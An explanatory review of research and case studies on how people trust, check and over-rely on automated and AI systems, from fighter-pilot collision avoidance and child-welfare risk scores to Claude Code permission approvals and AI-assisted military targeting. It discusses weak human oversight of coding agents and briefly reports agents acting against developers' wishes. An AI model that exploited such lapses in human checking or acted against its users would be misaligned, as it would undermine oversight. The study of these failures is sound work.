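Many people now use one AI system for several kinds of work. Biswas and colleagues tested whether people judge the system separately for each kind. In their experiment, 240 people made 7,200 decisions in total about whether to accept a simulated AI's output when checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks but stayed the same within each one.

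Participants carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Each additional 10 points in a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy at the end of one task was associated with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was not very specific. Suppose months of routine paperwork raise an officer's estimate of an AI's accuracy from 70% to 95%. If the same relation held, the officer would begin an unfamiliar crisis task with an estimate 7.5 to 10 points higher than it would otherwise have been, without having seen the AI attempt that task.

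Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but by about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, prescribes. A result that should have lowered an estimate by 10 points typically lowered it by about 5. Such slow learning would make it hard to correct a mistaken first impression during a short crisis.

This seems to conflict with the sharp drops that Yang and colleagues found after failures. The two results are compatible if people underreact to evidence in general, but less so to failures than to successes. The experiments also used different measures. A participant may say "I trust it much less" after a bad mistake and still lower a numerical estimate of the AI's accuracy by only a few points. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, these estimates were the main predictor of whether people accepted the AI's output.

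### Stated trust and actual checking

If ratings of trust predicted how often people check a machine, an employer could use a questionnaire to find the operators who check least. Some early evidence is encouraging. Muir and Moray, in *Trust in Automation. Part II* (1996), found that operators used automation when they trusted it and ran the process by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Lee's thesis also found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

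Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found no such link between trust and use among 17 active-duty military aviators who did several simulated flying tasks at once. They could hand any of four tasks to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Those who were generally inclined to trust technology also reported more trust in this system. But neither this inclination nor their trust after each of the four sessions predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they engaged it themselves or how often they accepted a prompt to do so.

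The task and their workload predicted more. They handed over steering and fuel management more readily than the other tasks, and accepted more prompts when their workload was high. This fits the idea that a crisis can increase reliance without increasing trust. An overloaded operator may switch on a system they doubt because they cannot do everything by hand.

With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a real connection. In a simple comparison between individuals, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to be significant at the usual threshold. Ranes and colleagues also measured whether aviators used the automation, not whether they checked it. Someone can leave an autopilot on for an hour and watch the instruments throughout.

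The pasteurisation experiments may have found a stronger link because they followed the same people through many trials. When a person's trust dropped after a fault, their use of the automation dropped too. The model that explained up to 87% of the variation also included a separate term for each operator's habits. It can therefore describe when a given operator will switch to manual control. But an employer who hands out one questionnaire a year needs to know whether operators with high trust ratings check the automation least, and the model does not show this.

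Lee and See offer an explanation for the looser connection between people. Even someone who trusts a system may have too little time to switch it on, or may find it more trouble than it is worth. Similarly, two operators may trust an alarm equally, but only one may be able to see a gauge to check it against.

Jones and colleagues' results show that people can also form a sound opinion of an adviser and fail to act on it. At the end, participants who had received no feedback rated, from 1 to 7, how often the adviser had been wrong. The average was 4.0 for the adviser that had always been wrong and 3.0 for the one that had always been right, yet participants had accepted the last answer from each equally often. Participants who had received feedback rated the consistently wrong adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% had still ended up agreeing with it.

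Even an honest and accurate rating may be too coarse for the most reliable machines. An operator who believes that a system is right 99% of the time and one who believes that it is right 99.9% of the time would probably both circle 10 on a ten-point scale, but under the rule with a threshold of 1 in 120, only the first should check the system.

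## What people do after months or years with a system

The theories of trust differ most in what they predict about people with years of experience, so studies of people at work are more useful here than another short laboratory experiment. They also cover decisions that most experiments leave out, such as whether to switch a machine off, silence its warnings or tell it to stop asking for approval. People at work can often do these things. They usually do them on an ordinary day, and the setting is still in place when something goes wrong.

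### Fighter pilots and the automatic pull-up

In 2014 the US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on its F-16 fighters. As Niedober, Ho and colleagues explain in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and hands control back. The designers wanted to save pilots who had become disoriented or passed out under high acceleration.

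This system acts by itself, so pilots have no advice to follow. Over-reliance would mean watching the ground less closely, or flying lower, because they expect the system to rescue them. Pilots can also reject the system by switching it off.

*How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017) reports that the system "met fierce resistance from the pilot community" and treats its late arrival as a case of distrust leading to deaths. Development had begun by 1984, so the delay lasted about 30 years. But distrust was not the only cause. According to Niedober and colleagues, the first version worked only in some flight conditions, and by 1996 the Air Force had no money left to develop the system further. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, adds that data storage was at first too limited for operational aircraft, and that the prospect of saving money eventually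 convinced the Pentagon. The length of the delay is therefore a poor measure of how strongly pilots objected.

To address the fear of needless interference, the designers measured how late an automatic pull-up has to begin. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. The designers found that pilots would consider an automatic pull-up a nuisance if it began more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. Pilots who are awake and know where the ground is will normally have pulled up by then, so the system should rarely interrupt them.

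Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust depended mainly on the system's ability to avoid false alarms and partly on knowing how reliable it had been in testing. Ordinary pilots had much less experience with the system. Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, used data collected from 142 operational F-16 pilots soon after the system arrived to study how their use of it related to how useful and easy to use they found it. Around that time, only about 12% of the pilots who answered a survey had experienced an activation. The other pilots' trust must have come mostly from training, the system's reputation and colleagues' stories.

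In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study planned to last four years (Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*). The pilots generally welcomed Auto-GCAS, and the researchers judged that they trusted it appropriately. The pilots kept a "healthy skepticism", and reports of lives saved strengthened their trust. Activations did not harm the system's reputation. Pilots attributed faults to hardware problems, perhaps correctly. But people who explain faults this way have no reason to doubt the system's judgement, so their trust can keep growing even though the system sometimes breaks down.

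The saves gave pilots good reason to trust the system. Brill and colleagues counted four confirmed saves by 2017. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. *Auto GCAS*, by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, puts the totals at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. One of these pilots was a student who had lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. Over-reliance probably didn't cause that emergency, but it could contribute to others, for example if a pilot flew too low because they expected the system to rescue them. A count of saves cannot show whether pilots have started getting into danger more often.

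Pilots might fly lower once they have the system. Their display includes two arrows that move together as a crash approaches. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots could use these arrows to fly closer to the ground, and interviews by Ho and colleagues also suggested that the cue could change how pilots fly on operations. Comparing how low pilots flew before and after the system arrived would test this better than asking them.

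Even if some pilots take more risks, the system probably saves lives overall. Its designers expected that it would have prevented up to 98% of past crashes of this kind. At 98%, pilots would have to get into danger 50 times as often for deaths to return to their old level. This assumes the system works equally well in these additional emergencies. It may not, because pilots who count on a rescue could get into situations the designers never tested.

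In a field study by Patricia Kahr and colleagues, logistics professionals who worked with an AI planning system also came to trust it more over time, although they recognised its imperfections. Their trust depended on the system's transparency and consistency as well as its performance. De Jong (2026) summarises these results in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*.

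Long use evidently does not always make people trust a system blindly. But both studies concern attitudes, which poorly predicted what pilots did in the engine-fire experiment.

### When warnings come too often

Before Auto-GCAS, the F-16 had six warning systems to keep pilots from flying into the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. These systems often annoyed pilots by warning them too early, and some pilots ignored them or switched them off. The number of accidents per flight hour did not change as the Air Force added more warning systems.

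This looks like a "cry wolf" effect, in which people learn to disregard true alarms after repeated false ones, but the unchanged accident rate is weak evidence for it. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, so some accidents would have continued even if every conscious pilot had obeyed every warning. Niedober and colleagues also credit ground warnings with greatly reducing such crashes in aviation generally, even though the warnings are prone to false alarms. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so they probably receive more unnecessary warnings than airline pilots.

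Ignoring a warning is also different from switching it off. A pilot who can see the valley floor may be right to ignore a premature warning, because the chance of a crash is tiny. In cloud, the same pilot might take the same warning seriously. A pilot who has switched it off will hear nothing in either case. An experiment whose participants can only obey or ignore each alert would miss this harm from false alarms.

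### Approving an AI agent's actions

Software developers face similar interruptions from coding agents, AI programs that write code and run commands on a computer. For a long time, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asked for permission before each action by default. Most of these requests are for safe, routine commands, so a developer who reads them all spends much of the day checking harmless commands.

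Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

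Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary instead of approving every step. This is plausible, but an interruption may not mean that the user was checking the agent's work. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help.

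Some of the rise in interruptions may also only replace refusals, because people who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing a request and have less need to interrupt it. Using the same figures, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reaches a more sceptical conclusion, that experienced users grant agents more freedom but do not intervene much more often.

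People also seem to supervise difficult work less closely. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, and found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. This is understandable, since approving each step takes longer when there are more steps. But it means that people may have the least oversight of the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

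Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether users would notice a dangerous action. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

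The testers could see the command in the request, so approving it was close to a commission error, probably in the weak form, where people do not look at the evidence. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than ordinary developers do. Those who received the dangerous command late in a session may already have been faster and less careful workers. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise how poorly people perform, because it published the result to promote an automated check that replaces the requests. Still, the drop is consistent with the complacency experiments.

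As with the mammograms, people and the automated check tended to fail on the same cases. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. Testers rejected 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% (six) of those it missed.

Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. That alone does not prove carelessness, because it would be the right rate if 97% of the requested actions were acceptable. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which shows that they are willing to disagree with it, although some of these rejections must reflect a change of mind or taste rather than a mistake by the agent. The difference between the two rates may also mean that people examine one large decision more closely than hundreds of small ones.

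Developers' own accounts are more favourable. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee described clicking through repeated requests without looking at them closely, and another sometimes went straight to bypassing them. The survey and Anthropic's experiment involved different people, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on self-reports of careful reading.

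Many users avoid permission requests, much as F-16 pilots silenced their warnings. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that weaknesses in users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the request had not made clear what the command would do to the user's files (some reports fell into both groups). Reading every request would therefore not have prevented all the problems, since even an attentive user cannot judge a command whose effects are hidden inside another file. These reports cannot be used to estimate how risky automatic approval is, because users don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

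Developers correct coding agents while working with them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which the agent's behaviour departed from what the developer wanted. Developers had explicitly objected in 91% of the episodes whose resolution appeared in the logs. About 90% of the episodes led only to extra effort or lost trust. But the logs cannot be used to calculate how often developers miss an agent's mistakes, because developers do not object to mistakes they never notice.

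### Child-welfare staff and a faulty risk score

A software fault let researchers compare how people at work responded to right and wrong outputs from the same system. Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that combined hundreds of data points about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. When the tool predicted a high risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

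The county later discovered that the tool had been using wrong data, such as zeros in place of facts about a family's history, which made some scores too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers had seen with the scores the tool should have shown. They studied decisions from the tool's first 17 months and from the 19 months before it was introduced. Their data covered 11,802 reports, excluding cases in which workers had no choice.

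Workers used the tool to choose different reports to investigate, though the share they investigated stayed at about 45%. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, and the increase lasted. But workers did not follow the tool blindly. They investigated only 66% of the reports it labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it had labelled wrongly.

The 57% is not a rate of commission errors, because most of the scores were correct or nearly so, and workers may have had good reasons to investigate that had nothing to do with the score. To estimate commission errors, researchers would need to know how often workers would have investigated the same reports without the label. If that rate was the overall average of 45%, the wrong label added 12 percentage points. These families were probably at higher risk than average, so the true effect was probably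 smaller.

The evidence on omission errors is clearer. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others.

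The investigations supported the workers' judgement. Among the investigated reports in that range, caseworkers decided that the family needed services in more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were less successful at recognising scores that were too high. They investigated these reports clearly less often than others with the same displayed score only when that score was in the highest range. They may have considered it worse to leave a child in danger than to investigate unnecessarily. If so, some apparent deference to high scores was caution. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. In cases of violent crime, the judges were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations than mistakenly harsh ones, a difference that an average over both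 kinds of mistake would hide.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did well. The workers knew what the caller had said, could look up the family's correct history in the county's records, and had time to do so. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Another suggested reason is that the tool made forecasts. Research on forecasting has more often found algorithm aversion, while research on automation bias has mostly concerned diagnosis.

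The study shows that trained staff can resist a faulty machine's output in real work with serious consequences. But the workers' advantages may disappear in an emergency. Someone with two minutes to act cannot search a family's records, and a crew that gets all its information from the machine cannot check that information against another source.

### What complicates comparisons over time

Few of these studies can show how long use changes the way people check a machine.

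| People | Time covered | What researchers measured | Known failures of the machine | Change in checking with use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 pilots | First year of a field study | Attitudes | Faults that pilots put down to hardware | Not measured |
| Logistics professionals | Long-term use | Attitudes | Imperfections that staff recognised | Not measured |
| Claude Code users | Up to about five months | Approvals and interruptions | Not counted | Fewer approvals of single steps, more interruptions |
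| Paid testers of Claude Code | One session | Response to a dangerous command | One planted failure each | Less checking later in the session |
| Child-welfare workers | 17 months with the tool | Decisions on real reports | Wrong scores | Not measured |

Only the Claude Code data in the table compare people with more and less experience over months, and even these partly compare different kinds of people. Anthropic's comparison, published on 18 February 2026, included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions between those dates averaged about five a day. Such people may have been more comfortable with automation from the start, rather than becoming so through experience.

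People who distrust a system may also stop using it, which changes the average even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose that 50 careful users check 60% of a system's outputs and 50 trusting users check 20%. The average is 40%. If 40 of the careful users give up on the system within a year, the average among those who remain is:

(10 × 60% + 50 × 20%) / 60 ≈ 27%

A researcher who compared only the two averages would conclude that experience makes people careless, although every individual checks exactly as often as before. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to follow the same people and record who leaves. They also have to count people who keep the system but switch off its warnings. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

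If experience makes people careless, an employer could retrain them or change the system, but if careful people are leaving, retraining the others will not bring them back. Both explanations lead to a similar prediction for a crisis, because the people on duty will be the ones who stayed, and they check less than a sample of new users would.

Systems also change over time. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session with Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have become complacent, or they may have had fewer mistakes to correct. Researchers would need to count the mistakes as well as the interventions to distinguish these explanations.

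The kind of mistake can change as well. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found that, over time, a smaller share of agents' failures involved the code itself and a larger share involved how agents interacted with developers. Checking habits that worked on last year's version may therefore miss the next version's mistakes. This makes experience with AI agents less useful than experience with a machine that stays the same for decades.

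Users may also take on harder tasks as they gain experience. People interrupt Claude Code more often on complex tasks, so this could explain some of the additional interruptions by experienced users. To isolate the effect of experience, a researcher would have to compare new and experienced users on the same task with the same version of the agent.

Finally, people may lose the skills they need to check the machine. De Jong points out that studies of repeated use have mostly examined whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they keep their ability to reason without it. Loss of skill can look like growing trust. Suppose a worker is right 85% of the time and the machine 75%. When they disagree, the worker should usually keep their own answer. If years of accepting the machine's answers reduce the worker's accuracy to 70%, it becomes sensible to follow the machine. An observer would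 see reliance increase, though the worker trusted the machine no more than before and each decision was reasonable. But when the machine failed, the worker would be less able to take over.

Long use need not have this effect on everyone. De Jong cites research by Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert, who tracked chess players' use of AI feedback over time and found that whether players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use it. A doctor might similarly stay in practice by making a diagnosis before looking at the machine's answer.

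De Jong also warns that reminders to think critically may stop working after many repetitions because people learn to dismiss them without thinking. Most tests of these reminders last a single session, so they could easily overestimate the long-term benefit. Even if a reminder keeps working, users may come to depend on it and stop questioning the machine when no reminder appears.

The child-welfare workers could recognise many wrong scores partly because they had done the job without any scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool's introduction would do as well. An agency with a similar tool could test this by giving workers hired before and after its introduction the same past reports with wrong scores, then repeating the test a few years later. If the newer workers missed more errors, their experienced colleagues' success would be a poor guide to how well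 the agency will catch errors once those colleagues have retired.

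## What accidents and near-misses can show

Accident investigators can study people using a system they have trained on while lives depend on it, a situation experimenters cannot create. The cases below come from air defence, nuclear warning and navigation at sea. In some, people followed a machine that was wrong, and in others they caught its mistake. In the most disputed case, a warship's crew shot down an aircraft that the ship's radar had tracked correctly, killing 290 people.

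### Patriot batteries in Iraq

In two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system fired on friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the system had classified friendly aircraft as attacking missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, operators saw the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen.

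The crews had little to check the icons against. Aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio challenge to show that they are friendly, but it performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Links to other radars were also weak, so a battery could be almost isolated. The batteries followed a largely automatic protocol, and the Army had trained their operators to trust the software. That would make sense in a heavy missile attack, when there is no time for debate, but in Iraq the crews faced nine missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

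In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) put most of the blame for the Patriot incidents on the organisation. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, training consisted largely of rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given it a strong reputation. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and fired only after a person confirmed the shot.

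Confirming a wrong target is a commission error only if the operator had better information and didn't use it. The crews may have had very little such information. They were also doing what the Army had taught them, so another crew with the same training might well have fired too.

The rate of friendly fire in these incidents depends heavily on the denominator. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts it at 18% of engagements, which matches two engagements of friendly aircraft and nine of Iraqi missiles. As a share of friendly flights, the same two mistakes come to about one in 20,000. Neither figure is the error rate given failure, which is how often crews fired when Patriot mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile. To calculate that, investigators would also need to know how often Patriot made this mistake and the crew held its fire.

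The 11 engagements also make it harder to judge the crews. In each, they fired at something the system had labelled a missile, and the label was right nine times out of 11. If a missed missile could kill many soldiers, these odds may be good enough to justify firing, for the same reason that it can be sensible to obey a doubtful alarm. The odds would be worse if the crews also ignored some false labels.

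### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing everyone on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracking, displays and weapons control. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, and that the crew did not seem to recognise this. In their later paper on West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues make the stronger claim that the crew rejected a correct identification, and they use the case to show how harmful algorithm aversion can be.

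The Navy's inquiry contradicts this. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, points out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which was a job for people. The system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing steadily and sending an identification code in a mode that airliners use. But Iranian military aircraft had used that mode too, so the code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian.

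The crew's first mistake began when an operator picked up a second code, in a military mode that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not sending it. The operator had pointed the equipment at the airport, which fighters also used, and its range setting did not follow the aircraft as it flew away, so the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The second code never reappeared, and the ship's main radar system held only the first, but the crew went on calling the aircraft an F-14, although one officer suggested that it might be an airliner. This mistake resembles automation bias, since the crew let one stray reading outweigh other evidence from their equipment.

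In the second mistake, a petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the screen in front of him, relying on colleagues rather than a machine. He later testified that he had no reason to doubt the men he worked with. Medical specialists advising the inquiry thought stress might have led the petty officer to perceive what he expected an attacking fighter to do. On this account, nobody read the correct altitude and then rejected it, so the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion.

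The false reports may have another explanation. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about the old number, the answer he got was accurate but described the Navy jet. A local airport's history page is weak evidence, but if the story is true, the crew read the computer correctly and were misled by the reused track number.

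The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reports that the crew had trained with Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat. They had never been in a real battle and had joined the Gulf force only six weeks earlier. At the time, they were fighting Iranian gunboats, and the ship was turning so sharply that books fell off desks. Flight 655 had taken off 27 minutes late and did not answer repeated radio warnings. It was in the air for seven minutes, and General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, estimated that the captain had less than a minute to make the final decision.

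Earlier decisions had also made the mistake more likely. After an Iraqi attack on another American ship in 1987, the Navy had revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains need not wait to be shot at. The captain of the Vincennes had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, and that officer's replacement had not finished qualifying for the post. Crist thought this removed a check on incoming reports. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude.

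Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft was still flying straight at the ship from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. If Crowe was right, the captain might have fired even with everyone reading the screens correctly, and individual bias explains less than the rules and the situation do. But Crowe was defending his own service and argued that Iran bore the main responsibility.

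### False warnings of nuclear attack

In September 1983 the Soviet Union's early-warning system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) presents this as the best-known case of a machine's error nearly starting a nuclear war.

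Petrov explained his reasons in interviews years later. The system showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more. His decision thus rested partly on a belief about how the United States would attack, which he could not have got from any instrument and which might have been wrong. Oko was also new, and he did not fully trust it, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. He admitted that he had been far from certain.

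American officers had faced similar alarms. In November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning system and appeared on its displays as a real attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer component twice produced false reports of missiles. Each time, officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected a launch and found nothing. Because they habitually went back to the original sensors, catching the error did not depend on one person's intuition.

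All four of these alarms ended safely, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if each alarm had a 50% chance of convincing the people on duty, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance that all four ended safely. The record is also biased toward safe outcomes, because a false warning that led to a nuclear war might have left no one to record it.

The officers had a strong reason for caution that a Patriot crew lacks. A needless nuclear launch would have been at least as terrible as a failure to respond, so even a fairly convincing alarm did not justify launching. A Patriot crew that waits for confirmation may be killed before it arrives. The same person might therefore resist a false alarm in one job and act on one in the other without being any more or less biased.

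### The Royal Majesty

In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island on its way from Bermuda to Boston. Soon after departure, the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna had come loose. The receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current, and showed the change in small letters on its display. The officers relied on the estimates for about 34 hours, by which time the ship was some 17 miles off course.

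The ship's officers had an independent radio-navigation receiver on the bridge that could have revealed the error. They plotted their position regularly but used the faulty positions, so each plot seemed to confirm the last. Before the grounding, one officer failed to see an expected buoy but told the captain he had seen it. The ship had been in service for about three years, so it was not an unfamiliar prototype. US investigators blamed overreliance on the automated bridge, along with poor training and design.

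This is the clearest case of automation bias in the group. The machine was wrong, and the officers had better evidence within reach and more than a day to use it. They were under no unusual pressure until the ship ran aground. Automation bias may matter as much in causing emergencies as in how people handle them. A laboratory session without danger is a fairer comparison for the calm hours before an emergency than for the emergency itself.

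### Complacency as an explanation

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues that complacency is a label people apply after the fact. An investigator knows that the machine was wrong and which instrument would have exposed the error. Anyone who did not look at that instrument then seems complacent, but calling them complacent renames the failure without explaining why the crew's behaviour made sense to them at the time.

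The Air France crash of 2009 shows how loosely people use such labels. Horowitz cites it as an example of automation bias, in which the pilots trusted an autopilot that told them they were not crashing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe nearly the reverse. In their account, ice led to inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched itself off. The computer then warned of a stall, which the pilots failed to recognise amid a flood of other alerts. The pilots believed the machine in one version and missed its correct warning in the other. (Kahn and her co-authors also discuss the possibility that years of automated flight had eroded the pilots' skills, which would be a third explanation.)

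Raja Parasuraman replied to this kind of criticism that researchers can measure complacency and predict when it will occur. In his 1993 experiment, for example, people missed more failures when the automation's reliability was constant, but only if they had other tasks to do. A theory that makes such predictions is more than a label because experiments could show it to be wrong.

Parasuraman's evidence shows that complacency exists, but Dekker's objection still applies to most verdicts that a particular crew was complacent. An investigator, like an experimenter, would have to show that the crew checked less often than was sensible, and few investigators have the records to show this. Even the Vincennes inquiry, which had second-by-second recordings of the radar data, could not extract the data from the display system that the captain and his senior advisers used. The Royal Majesty's officers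 left better evidence, because their charts showed which receiver they had been using.

### What accident records leave out

Investigators rarely study people who followed a machine without checking and came to no harm. One such case came to light by accident, in an email quoted by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita. Tesla's president wrote it in 2016 after testing Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He had become so comfortable with the system that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Weeks later, a driver who had been watching a film died when Autopilot failed to recognise a trailer. US regulators later examined nearly a thousand crashes involving Autopilot and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part, but there is no similar record of inattentive trips that ended safely.

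Accident reports alone can give a badly misleading picture of how often crews follow wrong advice. In an invented example, a machine gives wrong advice 100 times. Crews catch the mistake 80 times and follow the advice 20 times, and five of those 20 occasions end in an accident. Investigators would find that the crew followed the machine in all five accidents, although crews followed only a fifth of the wrong advice.

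Suppose the machine also gives correct advice 10,000 times, crews reject that advice 50 times, and five of those rejections end in an accident.

| | Occasions | Crew's mistake | Rate | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 100 | Followed it 20 times | 20% | 5 |
| Right advice | 10,000 | Rejected it 50 times | 0.5% | 5 |

Crews were 40 times as likely to accept wrong advice as to reject correct advice, yet the archive contains equal numbers of accidents from each mistake. Finding real accidents of both kinds therefore shows that both mistakes happen, but not that they are equally common. To compare them, researchers would need to know how often crews followed correct advice, which nobody records.

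Some failures are also recorded as successes for years. A faulty accounting system at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. According to Kahn and her co-authors, officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were thieves than that the computer system was faulty. As long as the convictions stood, anyone studying the records would have counted these cases as correct uses of the system.

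Hindsight affects witnesses as well as investigators. The Vincennes crew's memories conflicted with the recorded data, so the Navy called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist. Petrov's account of his reasoning has a similar weakness, because he gave it long after he knew he had been right, and the same reasons might have sounded like excuses if the missiles had been real.

### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

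The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest test so far of people reviewing a machine's work in combat. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System software. After about a month, the total was 11,000 according to the Trump administration (Democracy Now!, *The AI War on Iran*) or 13,000 according to O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

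Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and recommends targets and weapons. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven also uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, says that people make the final decisions about what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

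It is harder to establish how much thought each decision received. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that preparing about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had taken 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in 2026 one person had done the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. On his figures, each target took between 9 and 18 days of one person's time in 2003, and about five minutes in 2026 if that person worked 12 hours a day for 14 days. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and other people reviewed the targets afterwards, so this is only a rough guide to the time available for one stage.

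On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles destroyed a school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that once belonged to a neighbouring military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. Most of what is known about the review comes from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

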